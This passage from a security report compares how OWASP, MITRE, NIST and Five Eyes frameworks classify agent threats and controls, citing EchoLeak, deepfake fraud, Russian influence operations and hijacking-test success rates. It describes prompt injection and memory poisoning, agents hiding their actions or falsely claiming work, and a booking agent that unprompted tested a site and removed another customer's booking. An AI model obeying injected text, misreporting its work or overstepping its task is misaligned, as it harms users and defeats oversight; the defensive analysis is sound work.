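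EchoLeak gives each side some support. NIST's general catalogue already had a control for checking input, and Microsoft's filter was an attempt to do that. But the control doesn't explain how to check a polite email for instructions that only a language model would follow, so that knowledge has to come from specialist work. The last steps of the attack relied on a familiar web weakness called server-side request forgery, because the Teams service fetched any address it received. Closing that route would have stopped this version of the leak even if the model followed all of the attacker's instructions.

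The gym's mistake was of an even older kind. Its system let one customer cancel another's reservation, an access control failure that any competent review of the website should have caught, with or without a framework for agents. Andrew could find the flaw without knowing anything about hacking or wanting to try it, because his agent looked for it unprompted. Ordinary web security could have protected the gym's customers, but Andrew had no comparable checklist. Conventional methods don't cover the risk that a booking assistant, when asked about a waiting list, may test the website on a stranger.

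## How the frameworks classify misleading synthetic content

The gym's booking agent did harm by acting. An agent can also do harm by leading someone to believe something false, and a person can use an agent to produce fakes. The frameworks scatter these cases across many headings, because false content can involve an agent in four different ways. The picture desk's flood photograph illustrates all of them:

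- **Deliberate fabrication:** someone asks an agent for a convincing photograph of a flood that never happened and sends it to newspapers. The agent does exactly what its user wants.
- **Hijacked agent:** hidden instructions on a web page make the desk's own agent tell the editor that the photograph is new, although the agent has just found an older copy.
- **Unprompted falsehood:** nobody interferes, but the agent gives the editor a date it has made up.
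- **Deceived agent:** the forger has also set up a blog with backdated posts about the flood. The agent reads them and reports the flood as confirmed.

Hijacked and deceived agents are easy to confuse because a hostile web page misleads both. A filter for prompt injection might catch the instruction in a page that hijacks an agent, but it would miss a blog that deceives an agent using only lies.

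### Where the four situations appear

Most placements in this table are judgements based on the frameworks' definitions.

| Framework | Deliberate fabrication | Hijacked agent | Unprompted falsehood | Deceived agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's 17 threats | No entry | Human manipulation (T15) | Cascading hallucination (T5), deceptive behaviour (T7) | Memory poisoning (T1), communication poisoning (T12) |
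| OWASP Top 10 for agents | No entry | Trust exploitation (ASI09), usually after goal hijack (ASI01) | ASI09 if a person acts on it, cascading failures (ASI08) if it spreads, rogue agents (ASI10) if the agent is deceptive | Memory and context poisoning (ASI06), insecure communication (ASI07) |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026) | No entry | Prompt injection | Misinformation | Data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses |
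| MITRE ATLAS | Generate Deepfakes (AML.T0088) | Indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning | Only as a weakness for attackers to find | Tool data poisoning, deceptive tool responses |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Generate Content (T1683) | Outside T1683 | Outside T1683 | Outside T1683 |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Information integrity | Information integrity, loosely | Confabulation | Information integrity, loosely |
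| Microsoft's failure modes | No entry | Indirect prompt injection | Hallucinations | Poisoning of memory or a knowledge base |
| Five Eyes guidance | No category | Behaviour risk | Structural or accountability risk | Structural risk |

The lists written for people who build or run agents don't cover deliberate fabrication, because the agent has not failed in such cases. MITRE's two catalogues do cover it, because they classify what attackers do, and an attacker may need fake content. The table omits MAESTRO because that framework sorts threats by the part of the system where they arise. It would place the forger's blog at layer 2, when the agent retrieves it, and the editor's mistaken belief at layer 7.

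### Fakes that people make on purpose

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) defines deepfakes more broadly than most people do. Its "Generate Deepfakes" entry covers images, video, audio and text (such as a forged memo) that appear authentic, whether they imitate a real person or invent one. Attackers use deepfakes to impersonate someone in a phishing message or to get past an AI system, such as a biometric identity check. Generative AI tools take less skill than earlier ways of manipulating media, let one attacker reach many targets and can alter a face or voice during a live call. Much of the software has legitimate purposes, but ProKYC, a tool for defeating identity checks when opening accounts, was designed for fraud.

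MITRE gives its deepfake technique the top maturity grade, "realized", but the technique is hard to find in the catalogue. It is listed under "AI attack staging", a tactic MITRE defines as preparing an attack on an AI model, although many deepfakes target a person. Its platform labels are "predictive AI" and "enterprise", so a company that filtered the catalogue for "agentic AI" would miss it, even if the company's agent checked identity documents from strangers.

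In April 2026 MITRE added a sub-technique called "Deepfake-Assisted Phishing" to its catalogue. A few seconds of public audio can be enough to clone a voice, and attackers have used cloned voices in voicemails, phone calls and video conferences. The entry cites ten cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, including a video call with a fake finance chief that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. MITRE grades the sub-technique "feasible", although one real incident is enough for the top grade, "realized", so the label looks like a mistake or a leftover. Anyone who filters for "realized" techniques will miss this one, even though it is among the best-documented frauds in the catalogue.

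In April 2026, ATT&CK added a separate technique, "Generate Content" (T1683), with one sub-technique for written content and another for audio-visual content. The audio-visual sub-technique covers synthetic voices, live alteration of audio or video, and fabricated profile photos and identity documents, whether or not they were made with AI. MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026) lists five groups of attackers that have used audio-visual content, but mentions AI for only one of them, Contagious Interview, which made deepfake videos. Another group is listed for putting a branded graphic on its victims' desktops. Counts of T1683 incidents can therefore include content made without AI.

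According to MITRE, preventive controls cannot easily stop the technique because the forger works outside the company's defences and mostly out of its sight. Defenders should concentrate on related stages, such as the attacker's first attempt to get in. They should also avoid relying on "atomic indicators", single clues such as one known file or web address, which a forger can easily replace.

ATLAS lists two mitigations for deepfake phishing, detection and user training, so its outlook seems more hopeful. Detection software checks for signs such as unnatural facial movements, odd blinking or sound that doesn't match the picture. Training should teach staff to recognise synthetic voices, video and text, and to confirm sensitive requests through an independent channel, for example by calling a number they already have.

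The two catalogues disagree less than this suggests. ATLAS also lists detection as a mitigation for "Generate Deepfakes" itself, but a detector at the targeted organization can only stop a fake from working when it arrives, which is the stage ATT&CK recommends defending. ATLAS links training to phishing rather than to making deepfakes, which is more accurate than its placement of detection.

The call-back is probably the most durable of these measures because calling the real finance chief works equally well against a crude imitation and a perfect one, provided the employee does it. MITRE acknowledges that people often find AI-generated content hard to identify, so training in spotting fakes may go out of date as the fakes improve. Neither catalogue measures how often these defences succeed. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, has a page on MITRE's *Generate Deepfakes* that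 repeats the ATLAS definition but lists no artifacts, the files, messages and other traces through which D3FEND links an attack to possible defences.

### When an agent misleads its own user

OWASP's example of human manipulation (T15) is the invoice fraud in which a hijacked assistant gives an employee false bank details for a supplier.

The agent in the earlier manufacturer case needed permission to change the supplier database, but the assistant here doesn't, because the employee provides the authority. Least privilege restricts which systems an agent can reach and change, but not the content of its answers. The payment log correctly shows an authorised employee paying an invoice, so it doesn't reveal the assistant's role. Investigators may suspect the employee or the supplier before the assistant.

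Trust exploitation (ASI09) in the Top 10 is both broader and narrower than T15. It is broader because it does not require an attacker, so the invoice payment would qualify even if the assistant had misread a digit. The company would still have to find out whether the cause was an error or an attack, because text injected by an attacker may still be in a mailbox or in memory and could cause another payment.

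ASI09 is narrower because it requires the person to act. If the employee calls the supplier first and discovers the wrong number, no harmful payment takes place and the event does not count as ASI09. It would still be a goal hijack and a valuable warning, but a company that recorded only ASI09 events would have no record of it.

ATLAS describes the problem from the attacker's side and treats the user's false belief mostly as a means to another goal. Its entry on memory poisoning lists manipulating the user as one possible purpose. According to MITRE, attackers can also edit or delete messages in a user's chat history to hide what they did, and chat programs often don't display an injected prompt in a conversation that is already open. An attacker who controls an agent remotely may tell it not to report its actions. MITRE grades all these techniques "demonstrated", the middle grade.

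ATLAS lists user training as a remedy for phishing and for tricks that make people run malicious code, but not for agents that deceive the people they work for, where it would also help. Calling back to verify a request defeats a cloned voice, and it would also have protected the employee in OWASP's scenario, because in both cases the victim gets a bank account number from a source that seems trustworthy and needs to check it with a second source.

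### Falsehoods without an attacker

If the picture desk's agent gives the editor an invented date for the flood photograph, OWASP has three headings for the error, depending on what else happens. A single wrong date is "misinformation" in the list for language-model applications. If the agent saves the date and relies on it the following week, the error becomes a cascading hallucination (T5). If the agent reports that it ran a reverse image search when it ran none, this starts to look like deceptive behaviour (T7). OWASP presents T5 as an extension of "misinformation" and of the older "overreliance" entry, made more complex by the number of paths an agent can take.

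The 2026 edition of the OWASP list counts a credible-looking error as "misinformation" even when there is no attacker or large audience, whereas most people use the word for false claims circulating among the public. The entry concerns the reliability of an organisation's own software rather than propaganda campaigns, so its higher rank in that edition doesn't indicate how far propaganda has spread.

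NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1), which accompanies the AI Risk Management Framework, lists "confabulation" and "information integrity" as separate risks. Confabulation is NIST's word for what most of the field calls hallucination, and fits the invented date. Information integrity concerns the reliability of information more widely, and best fits the forger's flood picture. The profile therefore has a category for harm to public information, which the OWASP lists lack. Neither term identifies where an attacker got into a system, so a security team would still need one of the other frameworks for that.

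ATLAS includes hallucinations only as something an attacker might look for. One of its mitigations limits repeated prompts, which would slow down someone searching a model for hallucinations to exploit. For example, an attacker who discovered that the picture desk's agent often cites a website that doesn't exist could exploit this error by registering the address and filling the site with false reports to deceive the agent.

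### Agents that believe false material

The forger's blog is the hardest of the four situations to place. OWASP notes that agents may accept images, sound and video as well as text, so false material can reach them in any of these forms. But OWASP deliberately leaves the poisoning of the document collections that agents search out of its document on the 17 threats. It regards such poisoning as a basic problem of language models and refers readers to the "vector and embedding weaknesses" entry in its other list. The 17 threats cover false information only when the agent stores it (T1) or other agents send it (T12).

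When the desk's agent first reads the blog, T1 applies only if the session's short-term memory counts as memory, which OWASP's definition allows. If the agent then saves a note that the flood was real, T1 clearly applies. If it passes the claim to the agent that recognises places, the result resembles T12, except that nobody has tampered with the messages between the two agents. The first agent itself sends the false claim, having accepted it as true, so encrypting the connection or checking the sender's identity would make no difference.

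It is similarly unclear what counts as "stored" under ASI06, memory and context poisoning. If the EchoLeak email counted while it was in a mailbox, a blog on the internet might count too. On a stricter reading, the blog falls under ASI06 only when its claims enter the agent's memory. The stricter reading is more useful for choosing controls, because a company can restrict who writes to its agent's memory but not who writes blogs.

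ATLAS distinguishes better between malicious tools and falsified sources. Since July 2026 it has had a sub-technique for tools designed to return deceptive data or fake error messages, separate from "AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning", in which a working tool retrieves material that someone else has falsified. The desk should remove its image-search tool if the tool is malicious, but if the tool worked correctly and found a fake blog, removing it would achieve nothing and the desk has to question the results instead.

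Some checks for unprompted falsehoods also don't help a deceived agent. One guardrail MITRE recommends, a groundedness check, compares an agent's answer with trusted source material. It should catch the invented date, because no source contains it. But if the desk's software treats the retrieved pages as the source material, the claim about the flood will pass, because the check measures whether the agent reported its sources accurately, and the claim matches the blog.

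An agent that checks faces or identity documents can also be deceived by synthetic images. For example, a fraudster might open an account using a synthetic face that the agent accepts. In ATLAS, the fraudster's actions are "Generate Deepfakes" followed by "Evade AI Model". The false input deceives the agent but does not hijack it or cause it to malfunction in the usual sense.

### A Russian operation in Latin America

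On 8 October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to a covert Russian operation, which it calls "Dark Clark" in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The operation is a suitable test of the frameworks because it combined AI fakes with a good deal of material that was neither AI-made nor fake.

Much of the operation aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some of it aimed to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these circulated online, and at least some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

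The operators also used an invented person called Mia Clark to run the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It recruited local people, who apparently did research without knowing that they worked for Russians. Antoniuk reports that much of what the centre published was these employees' own work and not AI-generated.

*OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes how operators also deceived people directly by impersonating government officials, tricking schools into holding events that could serve anti-Ukrainian propaganda, and planting invented stories in legitimate media. In internal reports, the operators claimed that in May 2026 they had used a fake email address that seemed to belong to a regional education directorate.

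That detail comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), which also says that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior and that, in most cases, OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign content. Operators who report to a boss have a reason to exaggerate, so their claims of success need outside confirmation, which the fact-checks and denials partly provide.

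| Part of the operation | Entries that fit | What the entries leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Fake leaked documents | ATLAS: Generate Deepfakes. ATT&CK: Generate Content, written | The effect on readers |
| Scripts for fake recordings | The same; the recordings themselves would be audio-visual content | Whether AI made the recordings |
| Mia Clark | ATLAS: Generate Deepfakes, if AI made the persona. ATT&CK: Generate Content, if the operators made a profile for her | The front organisation behind the name |
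| Emails posing as officials | ATLAS: impersonation | Schools holding an event, which gives nobody access to a computer |
| Genuine research by unwitting staff | None | All of it |
| Stories in real news outlets | NIST: information integrity | How the stories got past editors |
| Reports to a superior | None | All of it |

None of OWASP's 17 threats or ten entries for agents fits the reported activity, in which people used a chatbot and no agent was hijacked, confused or out of control. The misuse category in NIST's attack taxonomy fits in one respect, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia and the operators connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. But in that sense "misuse" describes only how they reached ChatGPT, not what harm they did with it.

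Phishing is another poor fit. MITRE defines it as sending messages to gain access to a victim's systems, and its deepfake version adds goals such as obtaining passwords or money. A school that holds a propaganda event has not lost passwords or money. The operators used phishing methods for a purpose that a security team would not normally look for.

The term "AI fakes" does not cover the centre's genuine research. People wrote the articles, so even a perfect detector would have passed them, but they deceived readers about who was paying for them. Antoniuk describes similar deception in an Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time, which used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The operation used ChatGPT to improve the articles and the pitches to editors. Even a fully accurate article would have misled readers about its author. Provenance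 marks record where a file came from, but they do not identify who is behind the person who sent it.

### Whether the frameworks protect the public

Security frameworks are often criticised for protecting the organisation running an agent better than the public that sees its output, and the definitions in several of them support this criticism. OWASP writes for builders and defenders of agent applications. ATLAS defines the "impact" tactic as harm to "your AI systems and data", and ATT&CK describes what the "target organization" can see. Dark Clark mainly harmed voters and newspaper readers, and the frameworks offer little guidance on that harm.

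The criticism does not apply to every framework. ATLAS's entry on deepfake phishing includes scams against private individuals. The safety half of Microsoft's taxonomy covers harm to users and society, and NIST's profile lists information integrity as a separate risk. Singapore's framework also classifies harms beyond the company that runs the agent. Protecting an organisation can also protect the public. For example, if the picture desk prevents a fake blog from fooling its agent, it also avoids showing its readers a flood that didn't happen.

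ASI09 covers a newspaper editor who trusts an agent and publishes a date it invented, but it doesn't naturally cover the 50,000 readers who then believe the date. Those readers never dealt with the agent and may take no action. An incident form based on ASI09 would record only the deceived editor, so the newspaper needs a separate rule, probably from its editorial code, for telling readers about the error.

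Defenders of the frameworks can reply that deceiving the public is a matter for platform policy and law. A bank's security team should not be judging political articles, and it cannot see a forger at work, as ATT&CK notes. A model provider sometimes can, as when OpenAI had the operators' prompts and internal reports, closed the accounts and shared information with the authorities. Its policy concept of covert influence operations also suits the problem better than a list of technical attacks does. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), about a different operation, defines these as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics by people who hide their identity or intentions. That definition covers the honest researchers' articles in Latin America, which a search for synthetic media would miss.

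This reply is convincing for deliberate fabrication, but Dark Clark also shows how limited one company's view is, since OpenAI didn't see most of the campaign content being made. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such activity seldom stays on one platform and may involve several AI models. Someone running an open-source model on their own computer has no account that a provider could close. The Iranian articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026, so editors at about a dozen outlets had 15 months to check on the invented journalists, which might have exposed them before OpenAI's report did.

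News outlets may matter more than social media companies in countering misleading synthetic content. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that campaigns seemed to reach more people when they placed false stories in established media than when they relied on fake social accounts. An editor who verifies a leaked document or a contributor's identity therefore protects the public at a point where neither OpenAI nor a security framework can help.

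The reply is much weaker when an organisation's own agent misleads the public. If the online shop's agent invents a refund rule, or hidden text makes a newspaper's agent vouch for a fake photograph, there is no hostile account for a platform to ban. Courts and regulators can act afterwards, but only the organisation can check the output before anyone sees it. The frameworks already identify most of the ways such an agent goes wrong. They would protect the public better if organisations rating those threats counted customers and readers among the people an agent can harm. OWASP's and MITRE's lists leave that decision to whoever uses them.

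## Controls on what an agent can access and do

A model that reads text from untrusted sources will sometimes follow instructions in it, so most technical controls are placed outside the model, in the software that connects it to tools and data. In OWASP's September 2026 announcement, Steve Wilson describes the aim as assuming that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and enforcing limits on what it can reach and do.

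The procurement agent in the Five Eyes guidance might, for example, be about to pay a routine £4,000 invoice from a printing firm. Several checks can apply before the agent makes the payment, and others apply afterwards.

OWASP sorts its controls into six playbooks, which cover the agent's reasoning, memory, tools, identity, human reviewers and communication with other agents. ASD's ACSC and its partners sort theirs by stage, from designing an agent to operating it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), covers identity and permissions, mostly through questions. OWASP's playbooks do not entirely follow the order of a payment. For example, the tools playbook lists a user's approval of financial transactions as a "reactive" step, although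 approval is useful only before the money moves.

### Identity and short-lived credentials

A payment system first has to identify the agent making a request. ASD's ACSC tells developers to give every agent its own identity, backed by its own cryptographic keys or certificates, and to keep a register of approved agents. Services then refuse any agent or key that isn't on the register, and staff regularly compare the register with the agents that are running.

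An agent proves its identity with a digital credential. If an attacker copies a permanent credential, the copy works until somebody notices. The Five Eyes agencies therefore recommend credentials that expire when the job is done, so that a stolen copy soon stops working. For high-impact actions such as payments, they recommend that the agent receive a credential only when it needs one and supply fresh cryptographic proof before every call. OWASP's identity playbook recommends much the same measures, plus multi-factor authentication for powerful accounts and repeated checks during long sessions.

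These measures keep out impostors and forgotten agents, and they limit how long a stolen key works. They don't stop a hijacked agent, because its credentials are still valid. Credentials alone also don't show whom the agent is acting for. Booth and colleagues want to link them to a particular user's identity, so that the payment system could verify both that the procurement agent sent the request and that a named buyer had authorised it.

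Much of the necessary technology already exists. OAuth, a standard for granting software limited access to an account, is MCP's main method of authorising agents. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities. It is still unclear how to apply such standards to agents, for example whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for only one task. Booth and colleagues limit the first phase of the project to agents inside organisations and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so the first phase would not help the Australian gym whose booking system Andrew's agent explored.

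The paper is still some way from becoming guidance. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The NCCoE has published a summary of the comments and is still collecting more before it drafts a project description, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. A NIST post based on those comments concludes that many of the weak practices are the same ones that have troubled identity management for decades.

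### Permission at each call

ASD's ACSC recommends sending every request to a central policy decision point, a service that checks the request against the organisation's current rules and allows or refuses it. An agent's identity alone doesn't determine whether it may take a particular action at a given time, such as paying an invoice.

The agencies use a customer-support agent to show what can happen when access isn't checked on each request. The company gives a third-party scheduling component broad access at start-up, and an attacker later compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on its stored approvals, so the attacker can use account functions that should have needed a new check each time. Poor separation between systems then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking each request would have helped only if the rules were also right. If they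 still allowed the scheduling component to manage accounts, the checks would have approved the attacker's requests to do so.

OWASP wants the software to check the user's permissions as well as the agent's, which is the most direct remedy for a confused deputy. Suppose a junior buyer who may spend up to £1,000 and a finance director who may spend up to £50,000 use the same procurement agent. If the junior buyer asks it to pay a printing firm £4,000, the software should refuse, even though the agent could make the same payment for the director. The remedy is weaker against indirect prompt injection. If the director asks the agent to process the day's invoices and one contains hidden instructions, the software checks the attacker's request against the director's limit.

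Least privilege is also harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. Booth and colleagues ask how to set an agent's minimum access in advance if its actions aren't fully predictable. They also ask how to treat combined information, since a user may be allowed to see several records but not the conclusion an agent draws from all of them.

Actions approved one at a time can add up to something nobody would have approved as a whole. An attacker who knows the £1,000 limit could have the agent make 20 valid payments of £900. Fernandez (2026) argues in *Agent Control Protocol* that a check with no record of earlier requests can't catch such patterns. His draft protocol keeps a ledger, adds recent anomalies to each request's risk score and can impose a waiting period. The argument is hard to dispute, though the protocol comes from one developer and its value is not yet known. OWASP's tool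 playbook likewise recommends looking for chains of commands that get around a policy.

### Limits on tools and their parameters

The payment tool's design can restrict the agent more tightly than any general permission can. The company could build a tool that accepts only an invoice number. Ordinary software would then look up the purchase order, check the amount and pay the account already on file for that supplier. An injected instruction to pay a different account would fail because the tool has no field for an account number.

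ASD's ACSC recommends both written "do-not-do" rules for the agent and hard constraints, such as safety rules in the service that receives a request. The hard constraints give much stronger protection. Written rules are part of the model's input, so injected text may override them, but a payment service, for example, applies its own rules regardless of what the model has read.

Both OWASP and the Five Eyes agencies want organisations to restrict which tools an agent may use. The Five Eyes agencies also want to restrict which versions it may use, because an update can make a safe tool malicious. OWASP asks developers to digitally sign tool definitions and prompt templates so that anyone can detect later changes. It also recommends limiting how often an agent may call expensive services, to prevent resource overload (T4). ASD's ACSC and the other agencies recommend plain tool descriptions in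 a standard format, because agents choose tools partly by their descriptions and pick those with persuasive ones more often.

The agencies also suggest dividing work between agents with separate roles, such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator". The procurement Reader would open suppliers' emails but could not make payments, while the Actuator would pay invoices but never see the emails. An attacker who hijacked the Reader would still have to get a false payment past any checks on the work it passes to the Actuator.

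These controls do not prevent harm that stays within their limits. If someone has already changed the printing firm's account number in the supplier database, the restricted tool will still pay the thief. An approved list is also less reliable for remote services, because their owners can change how they behave without issuing a new version.

### Isolation of code

Before paying, the agent might write a short program to compare the printing firm's prices with last year's. OWASP recommends running such code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to sensitive systems or the wider network. The sandbox limits processing power and memory, and the surrounding software resets or destroys it after each run so that hostile code can't remain. OWASP considers sandboxing especially important for tools that agents call through MCP or A2A, because those calls may bypass the screens where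 a person would normally give consent.

ASD's ACSC recommends separating high-risk agents from the rest, so that an attacker who compromises one can't easily reach the others.

A useful sandbox still has to let data in and out. The price comparison must return a result, and a hostile program could return false figures or an instruction for the agent. Sandboxes can also have flaws, as the researcher who escaped from OpenClaw's protected environment showed. Isolation also does not prevent a fraudulent payment that the agent makes through the proper payment tool.

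### Checks on memory and messages

After the payment, the agent may save a note that the printing firm now offers a discount for early payment. OWASP's memory playbook recommends that developers record the source of each note, accept lasting entries only from trusted sources, keep users' sessions separate and limit how long the agent retains sensitive material. If the company later discovers that a supplier's email was malicious, it can use these records to delete only what the agent learned from that email. Regular snapshots also let the company restore the memory to an earlier state.

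OWASP also recommends "probabilistic truth-checking" of new knowledge before the agent stores it. The playbook doesn't explain how to do this or how much certainty to require, and checking whether outside content is true is a large task. A developer can start on source records and snapshots immediately, but would have to work out most of the truth-checking alone.

For messages between agents, ASD's ACSC prescribes mutual authentication, in which both sides prove their identity, along with checks that each message is intact and recent. Without the check for recency, an attacker could record a genuine payment approval and send it again later. OWASP adds encryption and restrictions on which agents may talk to each other. These measures block forged, altered and repeated messages, but a genuine agent can still pass on false information it has accepted.

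Both documents therefore suggest that several agents should agree before a risky action. ASD's ACSC proposes this for moderate-stakes actions and adds human approval for high-stakes ones. Agreement is worth less if the agents all run on the same model or have all read the same misleading email.

### Monitoring and signed logs

Operators monitor an agent for unusual behaviour while it works. OWASP gives examples of signs that software can count, such as many calls to one tool in a short period or unusually frequent changes to the agent's memory. ASD's ACSC wants operators to compare what an agent says it intends with what it does, and to check its reports against independent records. An agent that reports a routine address update while changing a bank account should trigger an alert.

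An alert prevents harm only if someone or something acts on it in time. The Five Eyes agencies acknowledge that agents can act faster than the people monitoring them, and recommend rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. They also warn that some tools act outside the monitored system and that agents' long, repetitive records make real warning signs hard to find.

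Monitoring can also miss slow attacks. In OWASP's expense-claims example, an attacker keeps submitting slightly altered fraudulent claims until an agent that learns from past cases accepts them as normal. A monitor that updates its baseline from the same claims could come to accept them too. ASD's ACSC suggests comparing an agent with a fixed, approved baseline to detect changes in its goals. This also avoids the problem of slow attacks shifting the baseline, but someone has to revise it when the business changes.

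Logs help people investigate an incident afterwards. OWASP calls for cryptographic logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. One common method gives each entry a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes a logged £4,000 payment to £400, that entry's fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so each entry also needs a digital signature made with a key the attacker doesn't have.

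ASD's ACSC also recommends the simpler precautions of running agents in environments where they can't write to the logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. That review would have caught the request in the agencies' example, where an update agent deleted firewall logs because an insider asked it to.

Even an unaltered log may not show what prompted an action. Booth and colleagues ask how agents can keep verifiable records of their actions and intent, and how to trace each action to a person's authorisation. These questions are still open, and a model's account of its own intent could be wrong even if the record of it is intact.

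### Stopping and rollback

When an alert goes off, the company needs a way to stop the agent. ASD's ACSC recommends that agents stop by default when uncertain and refer the matter to a person, and that operators be able to interrupt a running task. In its playbook on communication between agents, OWASP tells defenders to isolate a rogue agent along with its memory and message history, withdraw its privileges, and watch for attempts to rejoin under another identity. Isolating the memory matters because restarting the agent with the same poisoned memory could restart the attack.

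Rollback restores an earlier version of the agent, its memory or its data. This works well for a database entry, but it can't retrieve an email that someone has read, and recovering a payment depends on the bank. The gym's booking agent removed another customer and could not undo it. ASD's ACSC advises organisations to put reversibility ahead of efficiency for now. For the procurement agent, that might mean holding payments to new accounts for a day.

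### The procurement scenario

The Five Eyes guidance describes how a company could lose control of its procurement agent, but lists its recommended practices elsewhere. The matches below between those practices and the scenario are therefore this report's judgement.

| What happens | Controls that would stop or limit it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| To reduce friction, the company gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts | Least privilege; separate agents for reading and paying | Each agent can still misuse the access it has |
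| The company checks permissions only when it installs the agent | A central check on every request | Outdated rules keep giving the wrong answer |
| Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output | Validation of outputs; strict limits when agents hand over work | A plausible falsehood passes the checks |
| An attacker compromises a low-risk tool | A register of approved tools and versions, with regular checks | The compromise may be hard to detect |
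| The attacker gains the agent's privileges through the tool | Isolation of the tool; credentials that expire with the job | The attacker can act until they expire |
| The agent follows crafted requests to change contracts and approve payments | A check on the requester's authority; limits built into the payment tool; a person's approval | Fraud within the limits |
| No alert goes off and the logs look legitimate | Monitoring of behaviour; records of what prompted each action | The company may learn of the fraud only after paying |

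The company could interrupt the attack at any row, but the first is best. If it had given the agent little access, an attacker who compromised a minor tool would have gained little. The next best control is the payment tool that accepts only an invoice number, because it works even if nobody notices the compromise. Better monitoring would shorten the attack but probably not prevent the first payment.

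The scenario also fits poorly with the agencies' general advice. ASD's ACSC says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and approving payments and changing contracts do not fit that description. On a strict reading, the company's first mistake was using an agent for this job.

### The Agent Control Standard

Each agent product has its own way of connecting security software, if it has one, so a company with agents from three suppliers may have to write the same payment rule three times. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is meant to let the same policy work with different products. It defines standard points, called hooks, at which an agent's software must pause and submit the next step to a policy.

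The Agent Control Standard project, coordinated by Zenity, launched on 27 May 2026 and had donated the standard to OWASP by September. Under the standard, a hook can fire when the agent receives a message, calls a tool, stores a memory or starts another agent. A separate program, the "guardian agent", then examines the step and allows, denies or modifies it before it takes effect. If the agent is paying a printing firm's invoice, for example, the guardian might allow the payment, refuse it because it exceeds the buyer's limit, or correct the account number.

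The May 2026 draft of the Agent Control Standard defines 16 hooks and two further verdicts, "ask" and "defer", presumably for cases in which somebody else must decide. It also has a mandatory core and several optional profiles. This makes adoption easier, but it means that two products can both comply and offer quite different protection:

- The core requires hooks for tool calls but only recommends one for storing memories. A compliant product might therefore let an agent save a poisoned note without the guardian seeing it.
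- The core includes a chain of fingerprints for the log. Only the audit profile requires that chain to cover the content of each request, and signatures belong to another optional profile.
- A provenance profile records where each piece of data came from. With it, a guardian could refuse to pay any account number that originated in an outside email.

Buyers should therefore ask which profiles a product supports. They should also confirm which "ACS" is meant, because Microsoft has published a separate "Agent Control Specification" with the same abbreviation.

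OWASP's standard specifies where a policy applies, but the company still has to write the policy. The guardian also needs to resist attack. Injected text can't override a fixed set of rules, but it may mislead a guardian that relies on a language model to judge requests, just as it can mislead the agent. The project was at an early stage when it published the Agent Control Standard roadmap, which scheduled a sample guardian for version 1 and native support for denying and modifying actions in MCP and A2A only for version 3.

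### NIST's control overlays

American federal agencies and many companies already choose security controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. An overlay adapts a selection of these controls to one type of system. An overlay for agents could specify what the existing controls on access and logging require when a model decides which tool to use.

NIST began the overlay project in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). It renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October 2026 because of the presidential order on terminology. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* covers planned overlays for five uses, including single agents and systems of several agents. The only draft it lists is an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. At the time of the renaming, NIST had listed no draft for either kind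 of agent system.

Organisations that need to work with SP 800-53 must therefore do the matching themselves, much as Reddy and Gujral did for EchoLeak. Because NIST didn't alter documents it had published before the renaming, anyone searching for the project's drafts should try both names.

### Measured success of attacks

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published a set of tests in January 2025 titled *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The tests used AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tools. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate task and came across data containing an attacker's instructions. CAISI counted the attack as successful if the agent completed the attacker's task.

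The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the best at resisting known attacks. The strongest known attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks and tested them on others, where the strongest succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system in advance. The model is old now, but the gap is still a good reason to distrust a low figure that a supplier obtained with known attacks.

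CAISI also examined five harmful tasks separately. On average, attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one attempt, and 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded at least once, so the agent must have consistently resisted some attacks, which the averages don't show. Attacks that got the agent to run a malicious script often worked. An elaborate theft of files worked less often, but would have done far more damage than the harmless email in another task.

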